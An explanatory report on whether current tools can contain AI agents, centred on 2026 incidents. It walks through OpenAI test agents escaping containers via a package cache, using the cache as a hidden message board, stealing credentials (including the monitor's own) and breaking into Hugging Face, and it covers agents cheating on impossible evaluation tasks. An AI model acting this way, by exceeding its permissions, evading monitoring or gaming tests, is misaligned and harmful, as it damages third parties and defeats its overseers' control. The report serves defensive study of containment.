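# Can current tools contain fast-advancing AI systems? Containment tools for AI cyber risk and their limits

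## What it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on computers as well as write text. Containment is the set of measures that limit what an AI system, or an attack made with one, can reach and affect. Some of these measures, such as isolated machines and firewalls, come from ordinary computer security and are decades old. Others, such as filters that check what users ask of a model, are specific to AI. The subject made the news in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, got into real computer systems outside the tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that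 evaluates AI models.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Text goes in, passes through one layer of weights after another, and comes out as new text (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). In this state, the model cannot open a file or contact a website. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets customers use the model remotely. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

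A model becomes an agent through its harness, the software around it that gives it instructions, tools and permissions. A tool is a program that the harness runs when the model calls it. In Rescorla's account, the harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools with descriptions. To use a tool, the model replies with specially structured text that names it. The harness recognises that text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer, which the harness passes to the user.

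An agent's tools can range from one that looks up a calendar to one that runs any command on the user's computer with all of the user's rights. Rescorla warns that this range makes it very hard to reason about the safety of any given tool. Adding a tool doesn't require retraining, because the model works out how to use it from the tool's documentation.

The model and the commands usually run on different machines. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the commands may run there too or on the user's laptop. An agent can therefore affect a computer only through commands that a harness accepts and a machine executes. A defender can intervene at the model's output, in the harness, on the machine that executes the commands, or in the network around it.

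Written instructions are a much weaker way to contain an agent. A harness can tell a model to stay off the internet, but Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that such text only guides what the model produces, and that later text can override it. They suggest treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every action has to go through the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory, files and network connections. In this comparison, the harness corresponds to the kernel.

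Pirch and colleagues then examined four widely used open-source agents that run on users' own computers, and none lived up to the comparison. Each mixed trusted instructions and untrusted outside text in a single context, the running text from which the model works. Each also ran the code that enforced limits on files with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. A privilege is a right to do something on a computer, such as changing another user's files. Anyone who took over the code that handled incoming text would therefore have the same rights as the code that enforced the file limits.

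### A coding task and its boundaries

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a bug in its online store's software. The agent has to install a package, which is ready-made code written by other programmers, and then run the project's tests to see whether the fix works. Its harness gives it one tool, which runs commands.

The company has those commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Inside it the agent installs the package, runs the tests, reads the error messages, edits the code and tries again. If a command asks for a file outside the project, the request fails. The agent works from an ordinary account, because an administrator account could change the machine itself, possibly including the limits on the agent. The job needs very little:

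| | What the job needs | What the agent should never reach |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The project folder | The developer's other files; settings that trusted software outside the sandbox acts on |
| Network | A source of packages | Arbitrary internet addresses; the company's internal systems |
| Credentials | At most a temporary token for downloading packages | Passwords, cloud keys, tokens for publishing software |
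| Privileges | An ordinary account in the sandbox | Administrator rights on the machine that hosts the sandbox |
| Other machines | None | The live web shop; customer records; other agents' sandboxes |

A credential is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. The right-hand column would matter even if the model always behaved well, because the package is code written by strangers and runs with the agent's rights. Its documentation might also contain a prompt injection, which is text that someone planted to redirect any agent that reads it. Rescorla writes that an agent's behaviour can't be trusted once it takes input from any third party, and that models sometimes misbehave even without an attacker. He describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

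The entry about settings matters because several commercial products have already failed on this point. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, describes findings by the firm Pillar Security on AI coding tools, including the code editor Cursor. Without breaking out of its sandbox, an agent could write a configuration file containing a command that the editor, which ran outside the sandbox, would later execute.

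Packages raise a harder problem. The agent needs them to finish the job, but free internet access would let it download or contact anything. The usual compromise is a package cache, an internal server that supplies packages so that sandboxes need not contact the internet. But the cache has to answer requests from the sandbox and fetch new packages from outside, so it connects to both sides of the boundary. It may contain a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone finds or exploits it. No patch for such a flaw exists yet, so an agent that finds one can use it to get out. Miner recounts that a package cache was the only route out of OpenAI's sandbox, and that the models got out by exploiting a vulnerability in it.

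An agent that controls the cache may find a credential there for a second server, and on that server a credential for a third. Spreading from one compromised machine to others on connected networks is called lateral movement. It often takes no further zero-days, because the agent can log in with stolen passwords.

The word "escape" fits this case because the agent defeated a working barrier. If an administrator had forgotten to block the internet, the agent could have got out with an everyday command, and the failure would have been a misconfiguration, meaning a barrier set up wrongly. Miner classifies the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 as misconfigurations. The instructions for those tests told Anthropic's model Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines did have it. Checking the network before a test can catch a misconfiguration, but the same check may well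 miss an unknown flaw in a cache.

### Three jobs called containment

The web-shop company is trying to keep an agent inside its assigned environment. This is the most favourable position a defender can have, because the company owns the sandbox, decides on egress control (the rules on which outside addresses a system may contact), can read the agent's records and can switch it off. These powers help only if someone notices when the agent goes wrong. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

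Developers also use "containment" to mean keeping a dangerous capability away from attackers. A criminal might use an agent to attack a hospital without the agent ever leaving the environment where the criminal put it. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the criminal chooses the environment and wants it connected. The developer relies on safety classifiers, separate models that flag or block dangerous requests and outputs, and on rules about who may use the strongest models. Rescorla rates such guardrails as modestly effective when the provider hosts the model, but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open-weight models.

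That leaves the organisation under attack, which must keep an intruder from spreading inside its network. It has no control over the model, the harness or the sandbox, and may not know at first that an AI system is involved. It can divide its network into parts and limit what each credential opens, so that an intruder who takes over one machine can't take over all of them. If Rescorla is right about sophisticated users, much of the burden of containment falls on these organisations, and Rescorla recommends that policy on misuse focus on its downstream effects.

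Doing one of these jobs well does little for the others, so the claim that "current tools cannot contain AI" can be true of one job and false of another. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of research on agents that can hack, observes that a filter on a model "blocks a moment of behavior" and does not contain an agent that already has access to a machine. The Hugging Face incident involved two of the jobs. OpenAI failed to keep its agents in, and Hugging Face then had to deal with intruders from a test it had no part in.

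### Why cyber evaluations are the hard case

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can attack computer systems. OpenAI's agents were working on one called ExploitGym when they got out. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent receives an input that triggers a software flaw and must develop it into a working exploit, an attack that uses the flaw. Siddik notes that the tasks cover ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel. The kernel tasks are awkward for whoever builds the test environment, because the agent practises attacking the same kind of software that many sandboxes rely on to separate it from the machine beneath.

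Testers also remove safeguards. A publicly released model refuses many requests to carry out attacks, and classifiers block others. If those safeguards stayed on, a low score might mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the safeguards stopped it from showing the skill. Developers want the score without safeguards because it approximates what an attacker could do after getting past them. For that reason, Scientific American reported, OpenAI loosened the protections that normally block dangerous hacking. Siddik adds that the evaluation ran without the classifiers OpenAI uses in its products, and with network access only through the package cache.

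The agent in a cyber evaluation has the fewest internal restraints it will ever have, along with instructions to attack, so the sandbox must provide the protection that several layers share in normal use. Disconnecting the sandbox from the network only partly solves this, because many tasks need software packages and some channel must always carry commands in and results out.

A security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* blames the test's design. People rewarded the model for reaching an objective, deliberately relaxed some of the controls and underestimated its ability to find an unexpected path. In the expert's view, this shows serious capability but no intent to escape. That is a fair reading of how the incident began, but "it did what it was told" fits the Anthropic incidents less well. In one of them, Miner reports,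 Claude eventually recognised that a system was real and did not stop. The dispute changes little for people who build sandboxes, because a barrier has to withstand the same commands whatever the model's intent.

Siddik concludes that an evaluation's environment is part of the security boundary, so it needs testing as much as the model does. Testers should list every tool, credential and path out of the environment, and try those paths before the run starts. Siddik also cautions that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures don't establish a common technical cause or how often such incidents happen.

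### Breaking in, breaking out and going further

Headlines on this subject have relied on the language of crime. Fortune (2026) complained that the metaphors "going rogue" and "escape" may add to the confusion they are supposed to clear up. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, keeps the word "rogue" and divides what it covers into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worries that without such distinctions people will overreact to some dangers and be complacent about others.

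Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, either by technical methods or by tricking people. Criminals have done it for decades. Sourbut puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year but still calls it largely manageable, because defenders keep finding and patching flaws. AI agents have now broken into systems too, at Hugging Face among other places. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI also tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source software project.

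An agent breaks out when it leaves the environment it was confined to, and Sourbut counts this as having happened too. Breaking out differs from full escape, which in the ordinary sense would put an AI system beyond its developer's power to stop it. In the two-machine arrangement, an agent that breaks out of a sandbox can run commands in new places, but its weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can still stop running the model. To escape fully, an AI system would need a copy of its weights, or some other capable model, running on computers the developer does not control. In October 2026, Sourbut described this as still hypothetical.

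Sourbut says the same of insider infiltration, in which AI systems would work against an organisation from within. The evidence here is less clear-cut. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes OpenAI's own report that between July 13 and 19 its agents used a series of exploits to "gain full administrator access to a research cluster". Platformer relays the fear that agents could keep such a foothold, bring in more capable models and compromise the company's security and monitoring systems. Administrator access to one cluster for some days is well short of that, but it is a step in that direction, and it happened inside the company that was supposed to be containing the agents.

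## Who says current tools cannot contain AI, and what the claims assert

By the autumn of 2026, a security writer, a model evaluator and OpenAI had all made statements that could be quoted as saying that nobody could contain AI any longer. These statements concern different tools, and most include a condition that changes what they claim.

### The claims and their scope

The narrowest claim is about sandboxes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, from September 1, opens by warning that under current systems AI laboratories "can no longer guarantee" that agents will stay in their test environments. This is a modest claim, since few security measures have ever come with a guarantee. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, telling Axios that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because a laboratory that hardens its sandboxes now will have much more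 capable agents in six months.

Cotra had just spent six days at OpenAI with two other researchers, studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. She was surprised by how obsessively the agents had reasoned about the system that would score them, even after they had found the answers. Her forecast depends on future agents having the same motivations, in which case, she said, they will try their hardest to find holes. Her remedy therefore focuses mostly on the models. She wants a new science and minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests. She used "losing battle" as a forecast and did not say that today's sandboxes can't hold today's agents.

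Containment can also fail without the agent breaking out of its sandbox. Bhushan (2026) makes this point in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, about tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The agents didn't need to escape, because the environment already let them do more than the testers meant to authorise. Narrower permissions might have prevented these actions, but a stronger sandbox would not have.

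Verma, of the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, emphasizes detection, arguing in December 2026 that we can't contain or control what we can't see. This is right for the many containment measures that work only once somebody decides to use them, such as revoking a stolen credential or shutting down a run. OpenAI, for example, could have stopped its agents on any day of the attack on Hugging Face, but it began to do so only after an alert on July 19. Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because a sandbox with no network connection can hold an agent whether or not anybody is watching.

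Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the most sweeping statement. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a Foreign Policy essay he reposted on his own site on August 3, he called "all attempts at control" futile. The attempts he listed were limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, blocking certain queries, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. He did not list sandboxes or firewalls. He called the break-out itself a "major security failure", which suggests he thinks better security was possible.

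Schneier argues that AI capability spreads. The Czech company Aisle reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's model Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals the leading American models. Schneier put any remaining American lead at a few months. Most controls apply only within one country or only to models in the cloud.

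Even if Schneier is right about the lead, it doesn't follow that every item on the list is "futile". Software makers can use a few months to find and patch flaws. He also complains that restrictions hurt defenders, because Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack and turned to a Chinese one. That is a good objection to how the companies had distributed access, but they could meet it by giving more defenders access without giving it to everybody.

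OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) says the company's models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems "absent sufficient safeguards". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

The condition in that sentence matters because the test ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI gave some evidence of their effect. On the same kind of test, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. Because this result measures only what a model tends to do, it offers no reassurance about an attacker who runs a similar model with their own instructions.

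The technical report also casts doubt on the idea that existing tools have stopped working. OpenAI wrote that isolation, strong authentication and least privilege (giving each user or program only the rights its job requires) "remain as vital as ever". It warned against assuming that any single control is fully robust and recommended several independent controls for each security objective.

Other statements are about people and institutions more than about tools. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called everyone with responsibility for frontier AI, including the AI companies, "completely unprepared". Luke Hinds, who runs the start-up nolabs, told Deslandes (2026), in *The security industry is unprepared for AI agents*, that the same is true of the security industry because its staff know firewalls and networks but lack expertise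 in AI. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports a milder view from the security expert Yagub Rahimov, who thinks human-led defences may struggle to match the speed of AI swarms but sees no need to panic. All of these statements could be true even if existing tools would work in more competent hands.

None of these people claims that no existing tool, or no combination of tools, could hold a capable agent.

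### From "cannot rule out" to "couldn't be reined in"

Some of the stronger versions of these claims emerged as people retold them. The clearest case concerns Astra, then an upcoming OpenAI model. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber capability level in its Preparedness Framework. It described the evaluations behind this statement as preliminary and noted that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

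Four days later, Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reported that OpenAI's tests had revealed "critical" capabilities "that couldn't be reined in". The article presented OpenAI's failure to show that a capability was absent as a discovery that it was present. It also added a claim about containment that has no basis in OpenAI's post. Most of the post lists ways OpenAI meant to rein the model in, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of every agent that used the model. OpenAI did pause internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, but a company can do that because its controls aren't good enough yet, without believing that adequate controls are impossible.

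The same thing happened in headlines, which have little room for qualifications. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* presented the possibility as something that had happened. The title of the Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control* (2026) is about human control in general, but its summary covers limits in testing and in how the United States governs new risks. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress put on its website, was more careful, and reported that OpenAI had halted some activities over the threat that the model "potentially poses".

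### The practitioners' answer

Many people who work in computer security found the discussion exasperating. They largely blame the incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions and see no new milestone in AI hacking, according to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

Snehal Antani, the head of the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that his team had experienced similar break-outs in 2019. A co-founder was running a prototype agent on his home network when it found the administration page of a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let the agent out of the network, and it began scanning other systems. Antani accused the AI labs of "fear-mongering" that was causing "a collective eye roll" among practitioners.

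Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, described a similar incident. In a basic hacking exercise, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. It worked out that the flag might be on the system behind the exercise and tried to break out of its virtual machine to get it. Peña's team had to learn to add guardrails and rules of engagement. Both men recommend treating an agent like an insider threat, an employee who might turn against the company, by limiting its permissions and logging everything it does on the network.

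The 2019 story is weaker evidence than Antani suggests, because that agent used a default password and got through a badly configured firewall. This was a misconfiguration, not an escape. OpenAI's agents used zero-days, which careful configuration cannot eliminate. Configuration still determines how much an agent gains by finding one, and attentive staff can cut that gain short. OpenAI's own account supports the practitioners on this point. In late May, a team there saw an agent with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't understand what the agents were doing. Axios's interviewees were surprised that laboratories lacked the controls to see such activity in real time, and Verma would presumably agree with them.

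Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they think it is a mistake to treat the control of agents as 30-year-old security practice in a new setting, because the methods will keep up with the agents only if companies invest in them. They have long argued that AI will resemble earlier technologies, and they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This is also a problem for the practitioners' case, because tools that would contain agents do little to prevent another such incident if laboratories don't use them.

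In an August 4 post, OpenAI (2026) attributed incidents at two outside testing partners to the way the tests were set up "combined with the advancing capabilities" of recent models. Both camps could accept that explanation, since it leaves open how much each factor contributed.

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to sell or defend. Horizon3.ai and Armadin sell security work done by AI agents, so they need customers to believe that such agents are manageable. Hinds sells protection for agents, so he gains if companies think their current protection is inadequate. OpenAI gains from appearing both careful and powerful. ORX's *OpenAI agent autonomously conducts cyberattack at tech firm in testing* relays an expert's suggestion to the BBC that OpenAI wanted to show off its capabilities against those of Anthropic's Mythos, and Schneier complained that the company had turned its failure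 into "a PR opportunity". Attributing the attack to a remarkably capable agent also serves OpenAI better than attributing it to negligence, particularly if companies become liable for what their agents do, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose. METR is a nonprofit, but the enforced standards that Cotra wants would probably mean more work for evaluators.

People with these interests can still be right, but details that outsiders can check, such as which control an agent got past and how, deserve more weight than anyone's opinion of how impressive the agents were.

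### Is containment impossible in principle?

A much older paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), argues that fundamental limits of computing make it impossible to contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. It appeared in a journal in 2021. If the argument works, no amount of engineering will make containment possible.

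It rests on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, which will happen. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. If the prediction is that the program will stop, it loops for ever, and if the prediction is that it will loop, it stops. Either way, the procedure is wrong about this program.

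Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They call it containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that *R*(*D*) will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function *Harm*(*R*, *D*) that always finishes and always correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. A second function, *Control*, then disables the program if it would harm humans and runs it if it would not.

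The proof shows that *Harm* cannot exist:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*(*T*, *I*), which first runs *T* on *I* and then runs *HarmHumans*, a routine that does harm. The first part is harmless, because *T* runs in isolation from the world.
3. *HaltHarm* reaches the harmful routine only if *T* finishes. It therefore harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
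4. Now suppose that *Harm* exists, and ask it about *HaltHarm* with the input (*T*, *I*). It answers "yes" exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so *Harm* doesn't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can simulate any program on any input and has at least one harmful operation available. Deciding whether it will do harm then includes deciding every instance of the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

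*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a program that goes through the even numbers, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, past the number two million, and it never performed the forbidden action. That result is no evidence about what the program would do at the next number that nobody has checked.

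The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. Any ordinary programming language can simulate any program, so the same reasoning would show that nobody can contain the scripts on a web page, yet browsers routinely run strangers' scripts in sandboxes. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the world runs billions of programs without proof of safety and is confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but that is a separate judgement, which the theorem does not support.

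The theorem also rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for *every* program. Engineers prove particular kinds of program safe, for instance in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting a superintelligence in this way would defeat its purpose, since people would want it for problems like epidemics and climate change. This is a reasonable argument about usefulness, but it implies that containment is possible if people give up enough of that usefulness.

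### Blocking an action without predicting it

The definition of "containable" describes a check that predicts everything a program will do from its code and allows only harmless programs to run. A sandbox instead restricts what a program can do while it runs. For example, a barrier around *HaltHarm* could refuse every call to the harmful routine. This works whether or not *T* finishes, because *HaltHarm* makes the call only after *T* finishes, and the barrier would then refuse it.

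Pérez-Acle works out what remains possible in general. For a rule of the form "never do this", watching a program catches every violation, although no amount of watching clears the program for good. A gatekeeper who has to decide beforehand can use a list that is easy to check and errs on the side of refusal. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* of admitted programs with

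*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

so that *A* includes everything in *O* and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when some *A* of this kind is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always tell in finite time whether a program belongs to it. Linux already works this way in one place. Its eBPF verifier admits small programs into the kernel only if it can prove them safe, and it turns away some safe ones that it can't prove. The web shop's sandbox follows the same principle when it allows package downloads and refuses all other connections, most of which would have done no harm.

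Pérez-Acle used tiny abstract machines with three to five internal states to measure how many acceptable machines a crude list rejects. A list that admits only machines containing no forbidden action never let an unsafe one through, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. A list that admits only machines that publish nothing can't leak a secret, but it accepted even fewer of the acceptable machines, 35.3% with three states and 10.9% with five. Cleverer lists would do better, and these percentages are not forecasts for real agents. They do show that the share of acceptable machines rejected rises quickly with size, even among very small machines.

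One could try to avoid this drawback by checking each program more thoroughly before it runs. Pérez-Acle proves that a check that is always right about a program's first *T* steps must, in the worst case, take about as long as running those steps in a sandbox. A faster check must abstain or make mistakes on some programs. Such mistakes were rare in a test on 2.2 million random programs, where watching the first 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Most programs that defeat quick checks were designed to, so the result is reassuring for ordinary software but much less so for an agent trying to get past a checker.

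Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw a different conclusion from the same mathematics. Since nobody can verify an arbitrary AI model after it is built, they want developers to put guarantees into its architecture, including one that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. Such a guarantee removes the halting problem, but the system could do a great deal of damage before it stops, so it would still need to be contained.

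The reply to Alfonseca and colleagues also has a weakness, because it assumes that the barrier can recognise a forbidden action and has no flaws of its own. *HarmHumans* is a single labelled command, but a request to a package cache might fetch a package or carry a message to another agent, and the two can look much alike. The cache is also a large piece of software that an agent can attack. OpenAI's containment failed because of flaws of this kind, not because of the halting problem. The theorem does rule out a filter that can read any code an agent writes and always tell correctly whether it is harmful.

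### What would count as evidence

OpenAI's claim is the hardest to test as it stands. Whenever an agent escapes, its safeguards were by definition insufficient, so no incident could refute the claim. It becomes testable if someone names the safeguards in advance and lets capable agents attack them. The practitioners' view that the companies neglected basic precautions is also hard to test, because after any incident someone can point to a precaution that would have stopped it.

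The useful evidence on whether sandboxes work comes from deliberate attacks on ones whose configuration outsiders have checked. A single escape may reflect one bad configuration rather than a flaw in sandboxes in general, and a month without escapes may mean only that the agents didn't try to leave.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening sandboxes is a losing battle (Cotra) | Each new generation of agents gets out of well-configured sandboxes more often | The same kind of sandbox keeps holding against stronger agents that try hard to leave |
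| We can't contain what we can't see (Verma) | Agents get past barriers, and staff learn of it too late to limit the damage | Barriers hold with nobody watching |
| Control is futile because capability spreads (Schneier) | Open-weight models soon match restricted ones, and attackers do as much harm with them | Restrictions delay attackers long enough for defenders to patch the flaws |
| Agents defeat controls "absent sufficient safeguards" (OpenAI) | Agents get out without a named set of safeguards and stay in with it | Agents get out despite the named safeguards, which would make the claim too mild, or stay in without them |
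| Break-outs are old and come from neglecting basic precautions (practitioners) | The agents of 2026 fail against limited permissions, correct firewalls and good logs | They find new flaws and get past all of these |
| Containment is impossible in principle (Alfonseca and colleagues) | A proof that also covers barriers which block actions without predicting them | A barrier that demonstrably blocks every dangerous action and still leaves the system useful |

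## How agents left their test environments in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had put its model Claude Mythos Preview on a restricted computer and told it to try to get out. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) says the model developed a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, reached the internet and sent a message to the researcher in charge, who was in a park at the time. This was roughly what it had been told to do, but Futurism notes that it also posted about its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

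According to a footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the sandbox ran on a different computer from the model's weights, and the model reached neither the weights nor any of Anthropic's internal systems. In Sourbut's terms, it broke out without escaping fully. The test left open whether a model would attack its surroundings without instructions to do so, as agents at OpenAI were doing by May.

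### OpenAI's sandbox and the first warnings

OpenAI ran the agents' code in containers, with a separate container for each run. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. The containers had no direct internet connection. They installed software through a package cache, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers, and some jobs could also fetch web pages through a second service with central rules. OpenAI meant this setup to give agents a usable computer while keeping them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the separation between agents was weak from the start because many jobs logged in to the cache with the same credential, which let an agent read what another had left there.

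The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open. It kept looking for a way to get them and tried unsuccessfully to make the cache fetch them. On May 12, another agent that was missing a protein database left a note in the cache asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and started writing their own, using the cache as a message board.

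No barrier had failed before May 26, since the agents were using a credential that OpenAI had given them. That day, agents exploited a flaw that let them use the cache as a relay to the internet. One OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden connections at about the same time. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found an unknown flaw in how the cache renewed credentials and used it to make themselves administrators of the cache. Over the next week they created accounts and ran their own commands on its server. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the cache to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised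 that the run did not need to be stopped.

This decision looks like the most damaging one in the incident. Detection had worked, and staff knew which test was responsible and which server it was misusing. The agents did not gain the internet access that led them to Hugging Face until eleven days later.

The run continued until late on July 4, when the agents' traffic overwhelmed the cache and it went down. While repairing it, responders found an unauthorised user and software the agents had installed, and realised the agents had taken over the whole cache. OpenAI took the cache offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the cache without the shared credential and blocked the flaws it had found. OpenAI reported the credential flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7.

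The repair held for less than two days. Attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt cache failed on July 6, but one succeeded at 00:06 on July 8 (all times are in UTC). The agents had found another previously unknown flaw. Fixing the flaws that an agent has already used evidently reveals little about how many remain in software of that size.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

By the afternoon of July 8, the agents had a new message board, this time made of folder names in the cache. On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took over the virtual machine the containers ran on. One of them then tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It went through the cache instead, which had to stay reachable for packages.

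Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On July 11, an agent used such credentials to upload a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information while processing it. Later that day, agents got the servers to run commands. The boundary between customers' files and the company's machines failed because the software that processed uploaded data could treat part of it as instructions.

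Those machines held credentials for other systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker (a server that processes datasets) to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By July 13 they had run code on 41 production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging. They changed one private repository and proposed merging the change, but it never went into use.

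The agents' actions also affected other organisations. They broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. They also used a previously leaked credential to store stolen data and attack tools in an account at a service OpenAI doesn't name.

The attack faded on July 12 and 13 as large numbers of runs ended, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Nobody at OpenAI had stopped it. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion on its own, announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

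### Inside OpenAI's own systems

An alert about a different attack finally led OpenAI to its agents. On July 19, agents running on another internal model found signing keys and other material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache. They used these to become administrators of the cache again, then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Other agents escaped a container that day by exploiting a recent but already public flaw in the Linux kernel, so faster patching might have stopped that step.

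The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. They also created connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products, but its responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

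On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, and its first account, quoted by DW, described a "tightly controlled digital testing ground". The shared credential and the decision of June 27 make that description hard to accept, although the agents did need zero-days to get out.

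### What drove the agents

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some unsolved tasks may be solvable, but ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the flaw that the agent has to use. An agent given one of these could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board. Since hard tasks keep agents working longer, the figures don't fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

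The agents that faced these impossible tasks came mostly from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate. In training, the model had sometimes earned rewards for breaking into off-limits parts of its environment. It had also trained during the weeks when the cache provided a message board and a route to the internet, so the lapses in May may have taught it habits that it used in July.

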